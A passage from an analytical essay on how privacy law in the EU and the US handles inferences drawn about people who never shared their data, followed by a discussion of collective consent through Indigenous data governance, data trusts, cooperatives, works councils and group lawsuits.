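In case C-184/20 (2022), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission put most of each declaration online, including the name of any spouse or partner. A name isn't sensitive in itself, but readers could use it to deduce the sexual orientation of both the official and the partner. According to the law firm Wiggin, the court held that publishing data likely to reveal such a fact indirectly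 counts as processing sensitive data. *EU court*, a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons, states that one person's name can reveal sensitive information about someone else.

The partner named in such a declaration is in much the same position as Ruth, because the partner declared nothing. The Court of Justice of the EU noted that the law exposed people who held no public office, and said that naming them seemed to go beyond what was strictly necessary. The commission could have written "spouse" or "partner" instead of the name and listed that person's relevant interests. This remedy doesn't require the partner to object, or even to know about the website.

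In *Lindenapotheke*, a 2024 case about an online pharmacy, the court went further. It held that an order for medicines is health data even if the medicines are only probably for the customer, and that an order for someone else may reveal that person's health. A calendar entry that reads "drive Ruth to oncology" would surely be health data too.

In both cases the deduction was easy. The court has not settled how weak a guess can be and still "reveal" something. The service in the earlier example estimated a 36% chance that Ruth was a Baptist, based on one Baptist friend, and it is unclear whether that estimate would get the stricter protection.

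### Being told

A company that gets data about Ruth from someone else normally has to tell her within a month what kinds of data it has and where they came from. It doesn't have to contact her if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but it must then protect her in another way, such as by publishing the information. This is why Meta and WhatsApp put their notices for non-users on websites that non-users have little reason to visit.

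In September 2021 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined WhatsApp €225 million for explaining too little about its use of data, including the phone numbers of non-users in its users' address books. The commission's draft decision had accepted that a non-user's number stopped being personal data once WhatsApp had hashed it. Other EU regulators objected, and their joint body, the European Data Protection Board, overruled the draft because WhatsApp kept each hash next to the users who had uploaded the number. The decision made WhatsApp explain the uploads to non-users but let the uploads continue.

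WhatsApp challenged the board's decision. The EU's General Court dismissed the case in 2022, ruling that WhatsApp couldn't sue the board directly. In February 2026 the Court of Justice reversed that ruling and sent the case back without deciding whether the hashes are personal data.

A related ruling, *EDPS v SRB*, may help WhatsApp. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited comments from the former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It pseudonymised some of the comments, meaning it replaced the identities, and passed them to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that the agency had never told them about the transfer. The Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) explains that pseudonymised data is not personal data for everyone in every case. Inside Privacy's *EU Court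 of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* adds that one relevant circumstance is whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person.

The court judged the agency's duty to inform people separately, from the agency's own point of view at the time it collected the comments, so what Deloitte could see was irrelevant. By the same reasoning, a company that can identify Ruth must inform her even if it plans to disguise her record before passing it on. A recipient that can't identify her may have no duties to her, and can train a model on the disguised record.

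### The proposal to change the definition

The European Commission tried to write a version of this relative test into the GDPR. Its "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law proposed in November 2025, would have stated that data is not necessarily personal for one organisation just because another could identify the person. In a joint statement, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers to reject this because it went against the court's case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

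The member states have dropped the proposed change to the definition of personal data. A compromise text of May 2026 had already deleted it, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation.

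None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can the institutions negotiate a final text. In June, MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reported that the Parliament's draft largely preserved people's existing rights. The definition that covers the estimate about Ruth remains in force for now.

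Another part of the member states' position, which may matter more to Ruth, would let companies train AI on personal data under legitimate interests. The campaign group noyb says this would automatically put AI companies' interests first, even for people who were never their customers and for data that is decades old. Rudl describes it more cautiously, as permission to train where a legitimate interest exists, with a right to object. Either way, Ruth would have to find out which companies had her data and object to each one separately.

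### Seeing, correcting and stopping the estimate

Ruth can ask any company whether it holds data about her, and it normally has to answer within a month. If it does, she is entitled to a copy and to any available information about where the data came from. But a company that knows her only by her phone number can't find her record until she gives it that number. The company may also have to withhold the fact that her sister uploaded the number, since that is the sister's personal data.

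Two recent rulings strengthen Ruth's position if a company uses a score to make an important decision. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. In 2025 it held that a person can demand an understandable explanation of how an automated decision-making system used their data. These rights would help Ruth most after a refusal, because she would then know that something had happened.

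Correcting the estimate is harder. Wei and colleagues describe an "accuracy trap", in which people can correct facts but not the conclusions drawn from them. The insurer's 60% may be a sound estimate for women with Ruth's neighbours and friends, even if she has never smoked. She could send a statement saying that she has never smoked, but that would give the insurer the kind of information she had refused to share.

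She can also object to the processing and ask for the estimate to be erased. If she objects, the company has to stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue, and it always has to stop using the estimate for direct marketing. Objecting does more for her than erasure alone, because a company could recalculate an erased estimate from the same friends' data. Neither right obliges the company to delete everything it used, because her sister's own posts and purchases still belong in her sister's record.

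All of this depends on Ruth suspecting something. Otherwise, she has to rely on a regulator investigating on its own initiative or an organisation bringing a case for many people at once.

### The same person in California

Suppose Ruth lives in Los Angeles. The California Consumer Privacy Act applies to larger businesses and protects every resident, whether or not they are a customer. Its definition of personal information expressly includes inferences used to profile someone's preferences, characteristics, behaviour or abilities. In 2022 the state's attorney general gave the opinion that a business must disclose such inferences on request, whether it made or bought them, and even if it drew them from public records. The business needn't reveal trade secrets, such as the formula used to make the inferences.

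Her right to deletion is much narrower, because it covers only information that the business collected *from* her. Ruth gave the business nothing, so this right doesn't let her have anything deleted. She can still ask the business to correct inaccurate information about her and forbid it to sell the information it has.

The law also treats information about a household as personal information, but exempts it from the rights to see, correct and delete. If the sisters lived together and a company's profile said that somebody at their address probably had cancer, neither sister could demand to see it as household data. The law doesn't protect "publicly available" information, and its definition includes facts made available by a person the consumer told, if the consumer didn't restrict those facts to a specific audience. If Ruth mentions her diagnosis without asking her sister to keep it private,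 and her sister posts about it, a company could argue that the law doesn't protect the post.

California's Delete Act does considerably better. It applies to data brokers, businesses that sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship, which fits Ruth's situation well. Since January 2026, residents have been able to use a state website, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform, to send a single deletion request to every registered broker. Brokers had to start processing the requests in August and must check for new ones at least every 45 days. They have to delete both facts and inferences, including data that came from other people, and they can't sell new data about her later.

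The platform doesn't cover Meta's copy of her number or an insurer's own estimate, because neither is a broker's file. The law also exempts some data, such as files covered by federal credit-reporting law. Her sister's record, which shows where the sister lives and what she buys, stays on sale unless the sister also sends a request. A broker could also keep a model built from the deleted records if the model no longer identified anyone.

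*Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law*, a response to the article *Brokering Safety*, holds that such rights fail because the system can reconstruct and predict people over time, not because people use the rights badly. A standing request to all brokers partly answers that criticism, since Ruth doesn't have to repeat it every few months. The criticism still applies to companies that never sell her data and only use it to predict things about her.

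### A model that is nobody's data

Suppose an insurer trains a model on data from 10,000 customers who all agreed to it. One number in the model represents how much having a sister who smokes raises a person's chance of smoking. That number doesn't relate to any identifiable customer or to Ruth, who wasn't among the customers, so she has no right to see the model, object to its training or have it deleted.

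The insurer then runs the model on her address and her sister's habits and gets a figure of 60%. That figure is her personal data, so the GDPR now applies to it. If the insurer uses the figure to set her price and then discards it, a request for her data a month later might turn up only the price.

KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, discuss a related problem, models that memorise parts of their training data. They report that the European Data Protection Board judges whether a model is anonymous by how likely it is that somebody could extract personal data from it or get the data by querying it. They also point out that even when a model contains personal data, the data isn't a separate record that a company can look up and delete. California has taken a similar approach to the Board's since 2025, when its definition of personal information began to cover AI systems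 that can output such information. These rules might help Ruth if a chatbot had memorised her phone number from a web page. They do nothing about the figure for smoking sisters, which would be just as useful to the insurer if the model had memorised nobody's data.

Tech Policy Press' *AI Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* proposes regulating the capability to infer as well as the data, with enforceable impact assessments. The rules would then apply to a model before anyone used it on Ruth. This is easier to imagine for an insurer's model that predicts smoking than for a general language model, which uses the same ability to understand an oncology appointment and to organise a patient's calendar.

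### Solove's case against consent and sensitive data

Solove (2026), in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, argues that inference breaks two of the main supports of privacy law, including consent, which doesn't cover what a company later works out from the data. His example is Target's pregnancy prediction. He calls the idea that people control the data they share "a complete farce".

The other support is the special protection for sensitive data. If companies can infer illness from shopping, it becomes nearly impossible to say which data is sensitive. Solove thinks that if laws ignore inferences, companies can learn protected facts from ordinary data, but if laws treat all data that could be used to infer a protected fact as sensitive, that might include almost all data. Case C-184/20 shows the second problem, because if a partner's name is sensitive, so is a wedding announcement.

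His examples make inference look more reliable than it is. He writes that researchers used Facebook likes to infer drug use with 65% accuracy, party with 85% and race with 95%. These figures match a 2013 study by Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, which reported them as AUCs, not as shares of correct answers. An AUC of 0.65 for drug use is not far above chance, and the race model only distinguished African American users from white ones. The study also made its predictions from people's own likes, and Ruth has no likes. This supports Engelmann and Nissenbaum's complaint that people too readily believe anything can reveal everything.

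He also overstates the role of consent in Europe when he writes that the GDPR requires opt-in. A company that relies on legitimate interests doesn't need consent, and a company that has consent to record purchases still needs a legal ground for inferring a pregnancy. His first argument therefore applies best to American laws built on notice and choice. It almost understates Ruth's problem, because Target's customers, unlike her, agreed to something.

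A law can also avoid some of this problem by regulating inference instead of the raw data. Washington State's My Health My Data Act does this by counting inference as a form of collection and covering health information derived from non-health data. A company that worked out Ruth's illness from her sister's calendar would need Ruth's consent, unless the data was necessary for something Ruth had requested. Her sister's consent would not be enough. The Act would not treat a grocery list as health data until somebody used it to identify an illness. But Ruth would have to prove what a company had calculated on its own computers, which she can't observe.

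### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Wachter and Mittelstadt argued that European law gave people weaker rights over personal data inferred about them than over the facts they supply. The right they proposed would apply when a company bases important decisions on "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that are hard to verify and that invade privacy or damage a reputation.

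Before making such an inference, the company would have to show that the data is an acceptable basis for it, that the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision, and that the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. Afterwards, the person could challenge an inference that seemed unreasonable. An insurer that wanted to estimate Ruth's smoking from her sister's posts would have to justify using a relative's posts and show that the estimate was accurate. The duty to justify an inference doesn't depend on anybody's consent, so it would protect her from the start. But the right to challenge has the usual weakness that she must know about the inference.

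People may disagree about what is reasonable. An actuary might think it reasonable to use any fact that predicts claims, while Ruth might think her sister's posts are none of the insurer's business. Wachter and Mittelstadt recognise that the right they propose would also have to be balanced against trade secrets and freedom of expression. The reliability test also gives companies a reason to collect more data. If an estimate based on her friends' data is too weak to justify, the obvious way to improve it is to get Ruth's own shopping record.

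The case for a new right is also somewhat weaker than it was in 2019, because the rulings on partners' names, pharmacy orders and credit scores all gave people more protection against inferences under existing law. But none of these rulings requires a company to show beforehand that its method works.

### Rules that do not need anyone's consent

Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014), in *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, distinguished laws that empower people, for example by requiring consent, from laws that protect them whatever they agree to. He noted that many people click "I agree" to any statement on the web, and recommended adding more rules of the protective kind. A use limit is such a rule, because it forbids or restricts an inference or its use regardless of who consented.

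Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems that sort individuals by their biometric data, such as their faces, to deduce their race, politics, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban protects Ruth when she appears in her sister's photos, even if she doesn't know the photos exist. The act also forbids companies to build facial recognition databases by scraping face images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV footage. But the ban on sorting has exceptions, including some police uses, and doesn't cover inferences about health. It also applies only to biometric data, so a company that guesses Ruth's religion from her contacts doesn't break it.

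Some American states restrict data sales, and Maryland's privacy law, which took effect in October 2025, forbids companies to sell sensitive data even with the person's consent. It also forbids them to collect or process such data unless doing so is strictly necessary to provide a product or service that the person it describes has requested. Ruth has requested nothing, so on a plain reading a company the law covers is not allowed to hold data about her cancer at all, even if her sister uploaded it. This protects a non-participant more than most privacy rights do. The law exempts smaller companies and publicly available information. The attorney general enforces it, so its value depends partly on how many cases that office brings.

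Oregon has banned the sale of precise location data since January 2026, which can protect Ruth from inferences drawn from other people's data. If nobody can buy her sister's location data, nobody can use it to work out that the sisters spend every third Tuesday at a hospital. Unlike an individual right, the ban doesn't require anyone to prove that the sister's data is partly Ruth's.

Rules on personalised prices are weaker, and most require only disclosure. Since November 2025, New York has required most sellers who set a price by algorithm from a consumer's personal data to tell the consumer so. EU law requires online sellers to tell consumers when they have personalised a price by automated decision-making. A notice would solve part of Ruth's problem, because she would learn that a prediction existed. But she wouldn't learn that the data came from her sister, and the notice wouldn't lower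 the price. New York's law also exempts insurers.

A 2023 EU directive on consumer credit, which applies from November 2026, bars lenders from using special categories of data or information from social networks to judge whether somebody can repay. Under these rules, a lender can't rate an applicant lower because of her friends' posts, even if the posts predict her repayments well.

The law that most closely matches Ruth's situation is an older one, the US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008. It forbids health insurers to use genetic information to set premiums or decide eligibility, and forbids most employers to use it in hiring. Under the Act, a person's genetic information includes relatives' genetic tests and family medical history. If Ruth's sister takes a DNA test that shows a raised risk of breast cancer, Ruth's health insurer can't use the result against Ruth, whatever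 her sister agreed to. Congress left out life, disability and long-term care insurance, so in many states a life insurer could still use the result.

A company can obey rules like this and still act on the forbidden fact through other data. KC and colleagues give the example of a cancer survivor who has a legal right not to declare the illness to an insurer. The survivor has told a chatbot about a fear that the cancer will return, and later asks it for help with an insurance form. The chatbot leaves out the word "cancer" but mentions regular hospital follow-ups and a health-related career break. The insurer's software never receives the diagnosis but still rates the survivor as a higher risk.

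A rule can reduce this problem by listing what a company may use instead of what it may not. California has done this for car insurance since voters passed Proposition 103 in 1988. A driver's record, annual mileage and years of experience must count most towards the premium, and an insurer can add only factors that state regulations allow. Some of these still depend on strangers, such as the claims of other people in Ruth's area. But her friends' posts are not on the list, and the state must approve an insurer's rates before it charges them, so the state can find a forbidden factor even if Ruth doesn't suspect it.

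## What collective consent would require

Ruth's refusal does little because her sister, her friends and the strangers who resemble her all decide separately. Under collective consent, a group, or someone acting for it, makes one decision about data that binds all its members. For example, a tribe can vote on whether to allow DNA research, or a union can negotiate what an employer's cameras may record.

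### The case for deciding together

Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, imagines a former gang member, Adam, who regrets his past. He uploads photos of his tattoos to a site for tattoo enthusiasts and tags them as gang tattoos, hoping to help identify other members. A company buys the site and trains recognition software on its photos, and the police use the software to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. Adam agreed to the collection and approves of the use. A stronger right for Adam to refuse would not protect Ben, because Adam would never use it.

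Viljoen calls the relation between Adam and the company vertical and the relation between Adam and Ben horizontal, and argues that privacy law deals almost entirely with the vertical one. She objects even to treating the effect on Ben as an externality, because factory smoke is an unwanted by-product, while a company that collects data wants what the data reveals about other people. The price model supports this objection, since its platform profits from everything it learns about people who sold no data.

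Her alternative is democratic control, and her example is a town's water supply. Suppose the public water authority records every household's use so that it can plan for droughts, and a resident called Cate objects. Cate's refusal would achieve little, because data from similar households would reveal the same habits. If many people refused, the authority would plan badly, and the poorest and driest districts would suffer most. Viljoen thinks compulsory collection can be legitimate here, as long as residents have a real say in its purposes. A private company that collected the same data would give them no such say. Consent plays little part in this argument, and Viljoen says little about how the group would vote or who would belong to it.

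*Privacy as a Public Good* (Fairfield and Engel, 2015) starts from the economics of public goods. People enjoy a public good, such as clean air, whether or not they helped to provide it, so everyone is tempted to leave the work to others. Economists study this temptation with a game. Four players get 20 tokens each and can put any number of them in a common pot, which pays every player 0.4 tokens for each token in it. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 32 tokens. But a player who keeps all 20 while the others contribute everything ends up with 44, so purely selfish players would contribute nothing and stay at 20.

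In public goods experiments, players typically put about half of their tokens into the shared pool at first and less in later rounds. They contribute more if they can talk to each other or punish those who contribute little. Fairfield and Engel conclude that communities can manage public goods such as privacy through communication, framing and sanctions, without heavy-handed government.

A phone call might have persuaded both sisters in the price model to refuse. But the platform could also have paid one sister enough to sell whatever the other did, and the laboratory game has no buyer making such offers. Four players in a laboratory are also a poor guide to how a million strangers would behave. Regan (2016), in *Response to Privacy as a Public Good*, asks for a clearer concept of a group, more analysis of the platforms on which groups interact, and an account of what governments might have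 to do.

To work outside the laboratory, a collective consent scheme would need at least a defined group, enough coverage, a decision rule, an accountable representative, and power over how companies use the data.

### A defined group

Indigenous nations come closest to being a defined group, because many have citizenship rolls, councils and their own territory. In 1990 the council of the Havasupai, a small tribe in the Grand Canyon, allowed researchers from Arizona State University to look for a genetic link to diabetes, which was widespread in the tribe. According to Kabata (2024), in *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty*, the researchers found no link and gave up in 1991, but the tribe's blood samples were later used in studies of schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. Only 8 of the 23 publications based on the samples were about diabetes. Carletta Tilousi, a member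 of the tribe, learned of the other research at a dissertation presentation in 2003, according to *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities*.

Accounts differ on what people signed. Kabata reports that the researchers took blood from about 100 people in 1990 and about 130 over the next few years, without proper written consent. *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships* puts the number at about 400 and says all of them signed a form allowing research into "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". If so, each had arguably agreed on paper to the schizophrenia research, while their council had agreed only to diabetes research.

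Signed consent from every donor could not have settled the matter. The migration research challenged the tribe's account of its own history, so it affected every Havasupai, including those who never gave blood. A member who had refused to take part was in the same position as Ruth.

The tribe banned the university's employees from its land and sued, and 52 of the people who had given blood brought a separate case. In 2010 the university settled, paying $700,000 to 41 members (Mello and Wolf, 2010, *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*) and agreeing to return more than 100 DNA samples (Couzin-Frankel, 2010, *DNA Returned To Tribe, Raising Questions About Consent*). Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the researchers had owed the tribe anything beyond what they owed its members.

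First Nations in Canada have written principles for such cases. According to *Ownership, Control, Access, and Possession*, the steering committee of a First Nations health survey coined the term OCAP for these four principles in 1998. *Understanding OCAP®*, published by the First Nations Information Governance Centre, explains that a community owns its information collectively, just as a person owns personal information. Possession means physical control of the data, which the centre describes as the mechanism for asserting ownership. The Havasupai had no such control because the university kept the blood.

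An international group drafted the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in Botswana in 2018. GIDA's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* presents them as a complement to the open-data movement, which promotes sharing while ignoring differences in power. The principles are not law, so researchers have to follow them only where a nation, a funder or an ethics board requires it. *Seeking consent for research with indigenous communities* assessed 38 guidelines and found that they do not always explain how to put their values into practice.

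Even these groups have unclear boundaries. The US government's All of Us programme, which collects health data and DNA from volunteers across the country, includes participants who identify as American Indian or Alaska Native, many of whom may live far from any tribal land. USET SPF (2023), an organisation of tribal nations in the southern and eastern United States, argued that research on any of them should need a tribal review board's approval, wherever they live. But some may not be citizens of any tribe, and others may have parents from two tribes that would decide differently.

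The All of Us Research Program lets individuals decide whether to join. If it makes an agreement with a tribe, the two work out how the tribe will review studies that involve it, according to the programme's summary of its consultations. The programme also forbids research that could harm or stigmatise communities, which protects people whichever tribe they belong to.

Groups that exist only inside a model are much harder to organise. Suppose an insurer sorts people with 20 yes-or-no questions about where they live, what they buy and whom they know. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of answers, and the insurer can set a different price for each. Ruth belongs to one of these million groups. She doesn't know which, she has never met the other members, and the group may vanish when the insurer retrains its model, so the members have no practical way to meet and decide together.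 Collective consent can protect Ruth from this insurer only through a larger, named group, such as her town or country.

### Enough coverage

Organising a group helps little if a similar group sells its data. The earlier price model can show this with two villages of 100 people each in place of the two sisters. Everyone's type has a variance of 1, and the types of any two people in the same village have a correlation of 0.5. Between people from different villages, the correlation is also 0.5 if the villages are alike, but 0.2 if they differ. The table shows how much a platform learns about Ruth, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

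| Who refuses to sell | Villages alike | Villages differ |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Only Ruth | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Ruth's whole village | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Both villages | 0 | 0 |

If the villages are alike, getting 99 neighbours to refuse with her lowers the figure for Ruth only from 0.493 to 0.485. If everyone values privacy at 1.5, as the sisters did, the villagers would each give up a payment of about 0.26 and end up only 0.01 better off than if they had sold with everyone else. The other village may have held a fair vote of its own, but that vote exposed people who had no part in it.

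If the villages differ, the village's refusal gives Ruth nearly all the protection she could want. Collective refusal therefore works best for people who are like each other and unlike everyone else, which may help explain why it has gone furthest among Indigenous nations and in genetics. It would be far harder for most Americans of European descent, because even a small database can contain a third cousin of nearly everyone.

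The Navajo Nation, the largest tribe in the United States, has the broadest refusal of this kind. In 2002 it placed a moratorium on genetic research within its jurisdiction until it had a policy on such research. The moratorium applies to every study there without requiring any individual to object, so it covers people who don't know about it. Claw, Dundas and colleagues (2021), in *Perspectives on Genetic Research*, surveyed 690 Navajo people and found that 63% had not heard of it.

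But the moratorium is territorial. The 2010 census suggested that only about 47% of Navajo people lived on the Nation, and a citizen in Phoenix can still buy a DNA test. The result would reveal something about relatives who live under the moratorium.

### A decision rule

Consent in the ordinary sense would require every member of the group to agree. If each of 1,000 members independently agrees to a proposal with a probability of 99.9%, the chance that all of them agree is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 10,000 members, it is about one in 22,000. Members usually influence each other's opinions, which makes unanimity somewhat more likely, but one person will still often block a proposal that nearly everyone else supports. Unanimity is realistic only for something like a family, where six relatives with the same individual probability would all agree more than 99% of the time.

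Majority rule avoids the deadlock by binding the people who lose. If 510 members vote to share their data and 490 vote against, the 490 have been outvoted but have not consented, so the arrangement is closer to government than to consent. Under the EU's GDPR, consent has to come from the individual concerned, so a company can't treat the vote as consent from the people who voted no. It would need another legal ground, such as a statute or, for staff, a collective agreement.

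A simple majority vote also doesn't measure how much people care. If sharing gives each of the 510 a benefit of 1 and does each of the 490 a harm of 3, the group as a whole is worse off by 960. The 490 might be the people with an illness that the data would reveal. Clubs and unions usually protect such members by letting them leave, but leaving a data group is only opting out, and the other 510 people's records would still reveal information about them.

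Some Indigenous research has required permission from both the community's leaders and each participant. In 1985 the leaders of the Nuu-chah-nulth, in British Columbia, signed consent forms for a study of arthritis, and so did each person who gave blood. Under this rule, leaders can block a study even if some members want to take part, but they can't force anybody to join one. This seems a sensible rule for research, but it can't help a member who refuses to give blood and fears what the study may show about the whole community. It also wouldn't suit Viljoen's water authority, which needs data from households that would rather not supply it.

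Without a collective rule, some people still decide for others. Viljoen recalls that about 270,000 people installed the app that gave Cambridge Analytica the profiles of about 87 million. Each installer in effect decided for more than 300 others. A majority vote that overrules 490 people out of 1,000 is a milder imposition.

### An accountable representative

A thousand people can't all negotiate with a company, so somebody has to do it for them. They then need to know what their representative has agreed to and be able to replace that person.

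It can be unclear who represents a group. In 2009 researchers sequenced DNA from four San elders in Namibia. The elders couldn't read or write, so they consented verbally on video. Three universities and Namibia's health ministry had approved the work. After the results came out, organisations representing the San complained that the researchers should have asked them too. Kabata thinks their authority is uncertain, because the San live scattered across several countries and the South African San Council covers only one. Another researcher, Botes, found that San people in South Africa made such decisions individually, without consulting the Council. The San leadership's 2017 code of research ethics requires community approval but doesn't specify who gives it outside South Africa.

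Leaders whom everyone recognises as legitimate can still hold different views from their members. In 2017, 15 years after the moratorium began, the Navajo Times' *Tribe may be ready to allow genetic research* reported that leaders, researchers and even medicine men were "pretty much in consensus" about allowing such research. In the survey by Claw and colleagues, which began the next year, 46% of respondents were unsure about lifting the moratorium and wanted more education about genetics first. That figure is only a rough estimate because the survey recruited people mainly at public meetings and by knocking on doors, but it suggests that leaders were more enthusiastic than their members.

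The Navajo Nation has moved slowly since then. The Navajo Nation Council's *An Action Relating to the Health, Education and Human Services* (2024) proposed a working group to finish a research policy, with 14 voting members, including a medicine person and three community representatives. Diné College's *Voices of the Diné Summit Spotlights Genetic Research and Indigenous Health* (2025) reports that the moratorium was still under discussion that May. The Council's *Proposed Agenda of the Genetics Policy Development Working Group* (2026) lists members similar to those proposed, with one health department seat still to be filled.

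Outside Indigenous nations, the best-known proposal is the data trust. In 2019 Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence suggested that people could pool their legal rights over their data, such as the rights to see it and to object to its use, and place them with a trustee. Trust law requires a trustee to act only in the beneficiaries' interest, and a court can remove one who doesn't. Delacroix and Lawrence wanted many trusts with different aims, so a cautious person and a keen supporter of medical research could each find one that suited them.

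No trust of this kind seems to have attracted members in large numbers. Britain's Open Data Institute ran three pilots in 2018 and 2019, on wildlife crime, food waste and city services, but they mostly concerned data held by organisations, and the institute's lawyers doubted that trust law was the right tool. Delacroix and Lawrence later helped to lead a programme that funded a few small pilots. In Toronto, Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs proposed a civic data trust for a neighbourhood full of sensors. Viljoen criticises the plan for bundling permission to collect data with permission to use it. The company abandoned the whole project in 2020.

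EU law also makes collective consent difficult. People can authorise an organisation to send requests or complaints on their behalf, but they can't sign away their GDPR rights. A trustee in the EU would therefore be more like an agent whom each member can dismiss or overrule.

Even a trust that worked perfectly might not help Ruth. Viljoen notes that private trusts usually recognise only the people whose data they hold. Suppose Ruth's sister joins one and an insurer makes a good offer for the members' data. Because the trustee owes complete loyalty to the sister and no duty to Ruth, the trustee may have to accept the offer even though the data will raise Ruth's premium.

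Data cooperatives give members a vote on how the cooperative is run. At MIDATA, a Swiss nonprofit cooperative founded in 2015 that holds health data in personal accounts, an ethics committee also examines proposed projects, but each account holder decides separately whether to share data with a project. Several thousand people, a tiny fraction of the Swiss population, used its early app for tracking pollen allergies. MIDATA is more trustworthy with people's data than most companies, but it doesn't provide collective consent, because one sister can still share data that reveals information about the other.

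The EU tried to create a market for such organisations with its Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023. The act requires data intermediaries, which connect people who have data with those who want to use it, to register and remain neutral so that they can't exploit the data themselves. It also recognises data cooperatives, which may help members compare views and negotiate terms before they consent, but each member still consents individually.

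Only a few dozen data intermediaries had registered under the EU's Data Governance Act by late 2025. Eight months after the act began to apply, the European Commission opened proceedings against 18 of the 27 member states for failing to set up the authorities that were supposed to run it. The proposed Digital Omnibus would move the rules into another law, the Data Act, and make registration voluntary. India has created a comparable role, the consent manager, through which a person can give and withdraw consent in one place, but it too serves individuals one at a time.

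Viljoen cites a more hopeful survey by the Mozilla Foundation, in which nearly all the organisations building such schemes suggested that people would trust a collective of their peers more than themselves or the government. But the organisations were answering for their users, and they have an obvious interest in that answer.

### Power over uses

The Havasupai council represented a defined group and had the authority to say yes or no. It agreed to one use of the samples but had no way of noticing or preventing the others. The same thing happened to the Nuu-chah-nulth, even with two sets of signatures. The arthritis researcher found no genetic link, then moved to Utah and later to Oxford and took the blood samples along. Other scientists there used them to study viruses and population genetics. The samples came back in 2004, and the Nuu-chah-nulth have since set up their own research ethics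 committee.

American research rules can make the reuse of a group's samples hard to see. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* explains that federal human-subject rules don't apply to samples once researchers have removed the identifying details. The samples may still carry the group's name, and a study can still stigmatise the group. For *Genetic research with Indigenous Peoples*, researchers interviewed 42 people, including tribal leaders and review board members, who also described gaps in the oversight of genetic data.

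Workplaces have stronger mechanisms for collective consent. Since 1972 German employers have needed the agreement of the works council, which the staff elect, before they introduce technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The result binds everyone in the workplace, including those who voted for other candidates.

In a recent German case, an employer wanted to test new personnel software and agreed with its works council on which data it could transfer, such as names and work phone numbers. It also transferred salaries, home addresses and tax numbers. In December 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such agreements must meet the GDPR's standards and that judges can check whether they do, so a works council can't bargain away its members' legal protection. The Federal Labour Court then awarded €200 to the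 employee who had sued. The case is good evidence that a group's limits on data use can hold up in court, but €200 is too little to deter a large employer.

Workers can also gain power by pooling data instead of withholding it. Viljoen describes worker-data collectives that record unpaid hours and safety violations so that they can bargain with better evidence. WeClock, an app for workers and unions, is one such tool.

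Bargaining mainly protects the people inside the workplace. If an employer trains a model on data about its current staff and then uses it to rank applicants, the applicants had no vote. German works councils do have a say over selection criteria, including those that AI draws up, but applicants have to rely on current employees to protect their interests.

Representative actions, in which an organisation or a few individuals sue on behalf of many people, can cover people who never used a company's service. Combining the claims makes it worthwhile to sue over harms of €200 each. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that a German consumer association could sue Meta under data protection law without a mandate from any user. Since June 2023 every EU country has had to let approved organisations seek both injunctions and compensation for groups of consumers. Someone like Ruth would not have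 to know that anything had happened. A company might argue, though, that someone who never used its service isn't one of its consumers.

Courts differ on whether a group can claim for the loss of privacy itself. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court blocked a claim against Google on behalf of more than 4 million iPhone users, because each of them would have had to prove damage. Illinois has a law on biometric data that lets people sue without proving any loss beyond the violation. Two cases there involved people who had given no data to Clearview, a facial recognition company that had copied billions of photos from the web. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview accepted a nationwide ban on giving most private companies access to its database of faces. In the other settlement, which a judge approved in 2025, the people in the photos got a 23% stake, then worth about $52 million, in the company.

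The earlier settlement seems much better for Ruth. It paid nothing to the people in the photos, but it stops a shop from identifying her from a picture her sister posted. The later one makes the victims' payment depend on the success of the company that copied their faces.

### Objections and replies

A group decision takes choices away from individuals. A Navajo woman who wants to join a study of her own rare disease can't do so on the Navajo Nation, however well she understands the risks. The two-permission rule keeps everyone's right to refuse but doesn't help her. If she could join, though, her relatives would lose the choice of keeping their genes out of the study, so someone loses a choice under any arrangement. Her loss is probably worse when the disease is serious and the study is careful, so a good rule would include a way to grant exceptions.

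Leaders may also act in their own interest. A company that would otherwise need to persuade 1,000 people needs to persuade only their representative, and a data cooperative funded by buyers' fees has a reason to approve every buyer. Elections, published contracts and outside audits reduce this risk but do not remove it. But private companies already make many of these decisions without an election. GEDmatch's owners, for example, changed the rules for police searches without asking users to vote.

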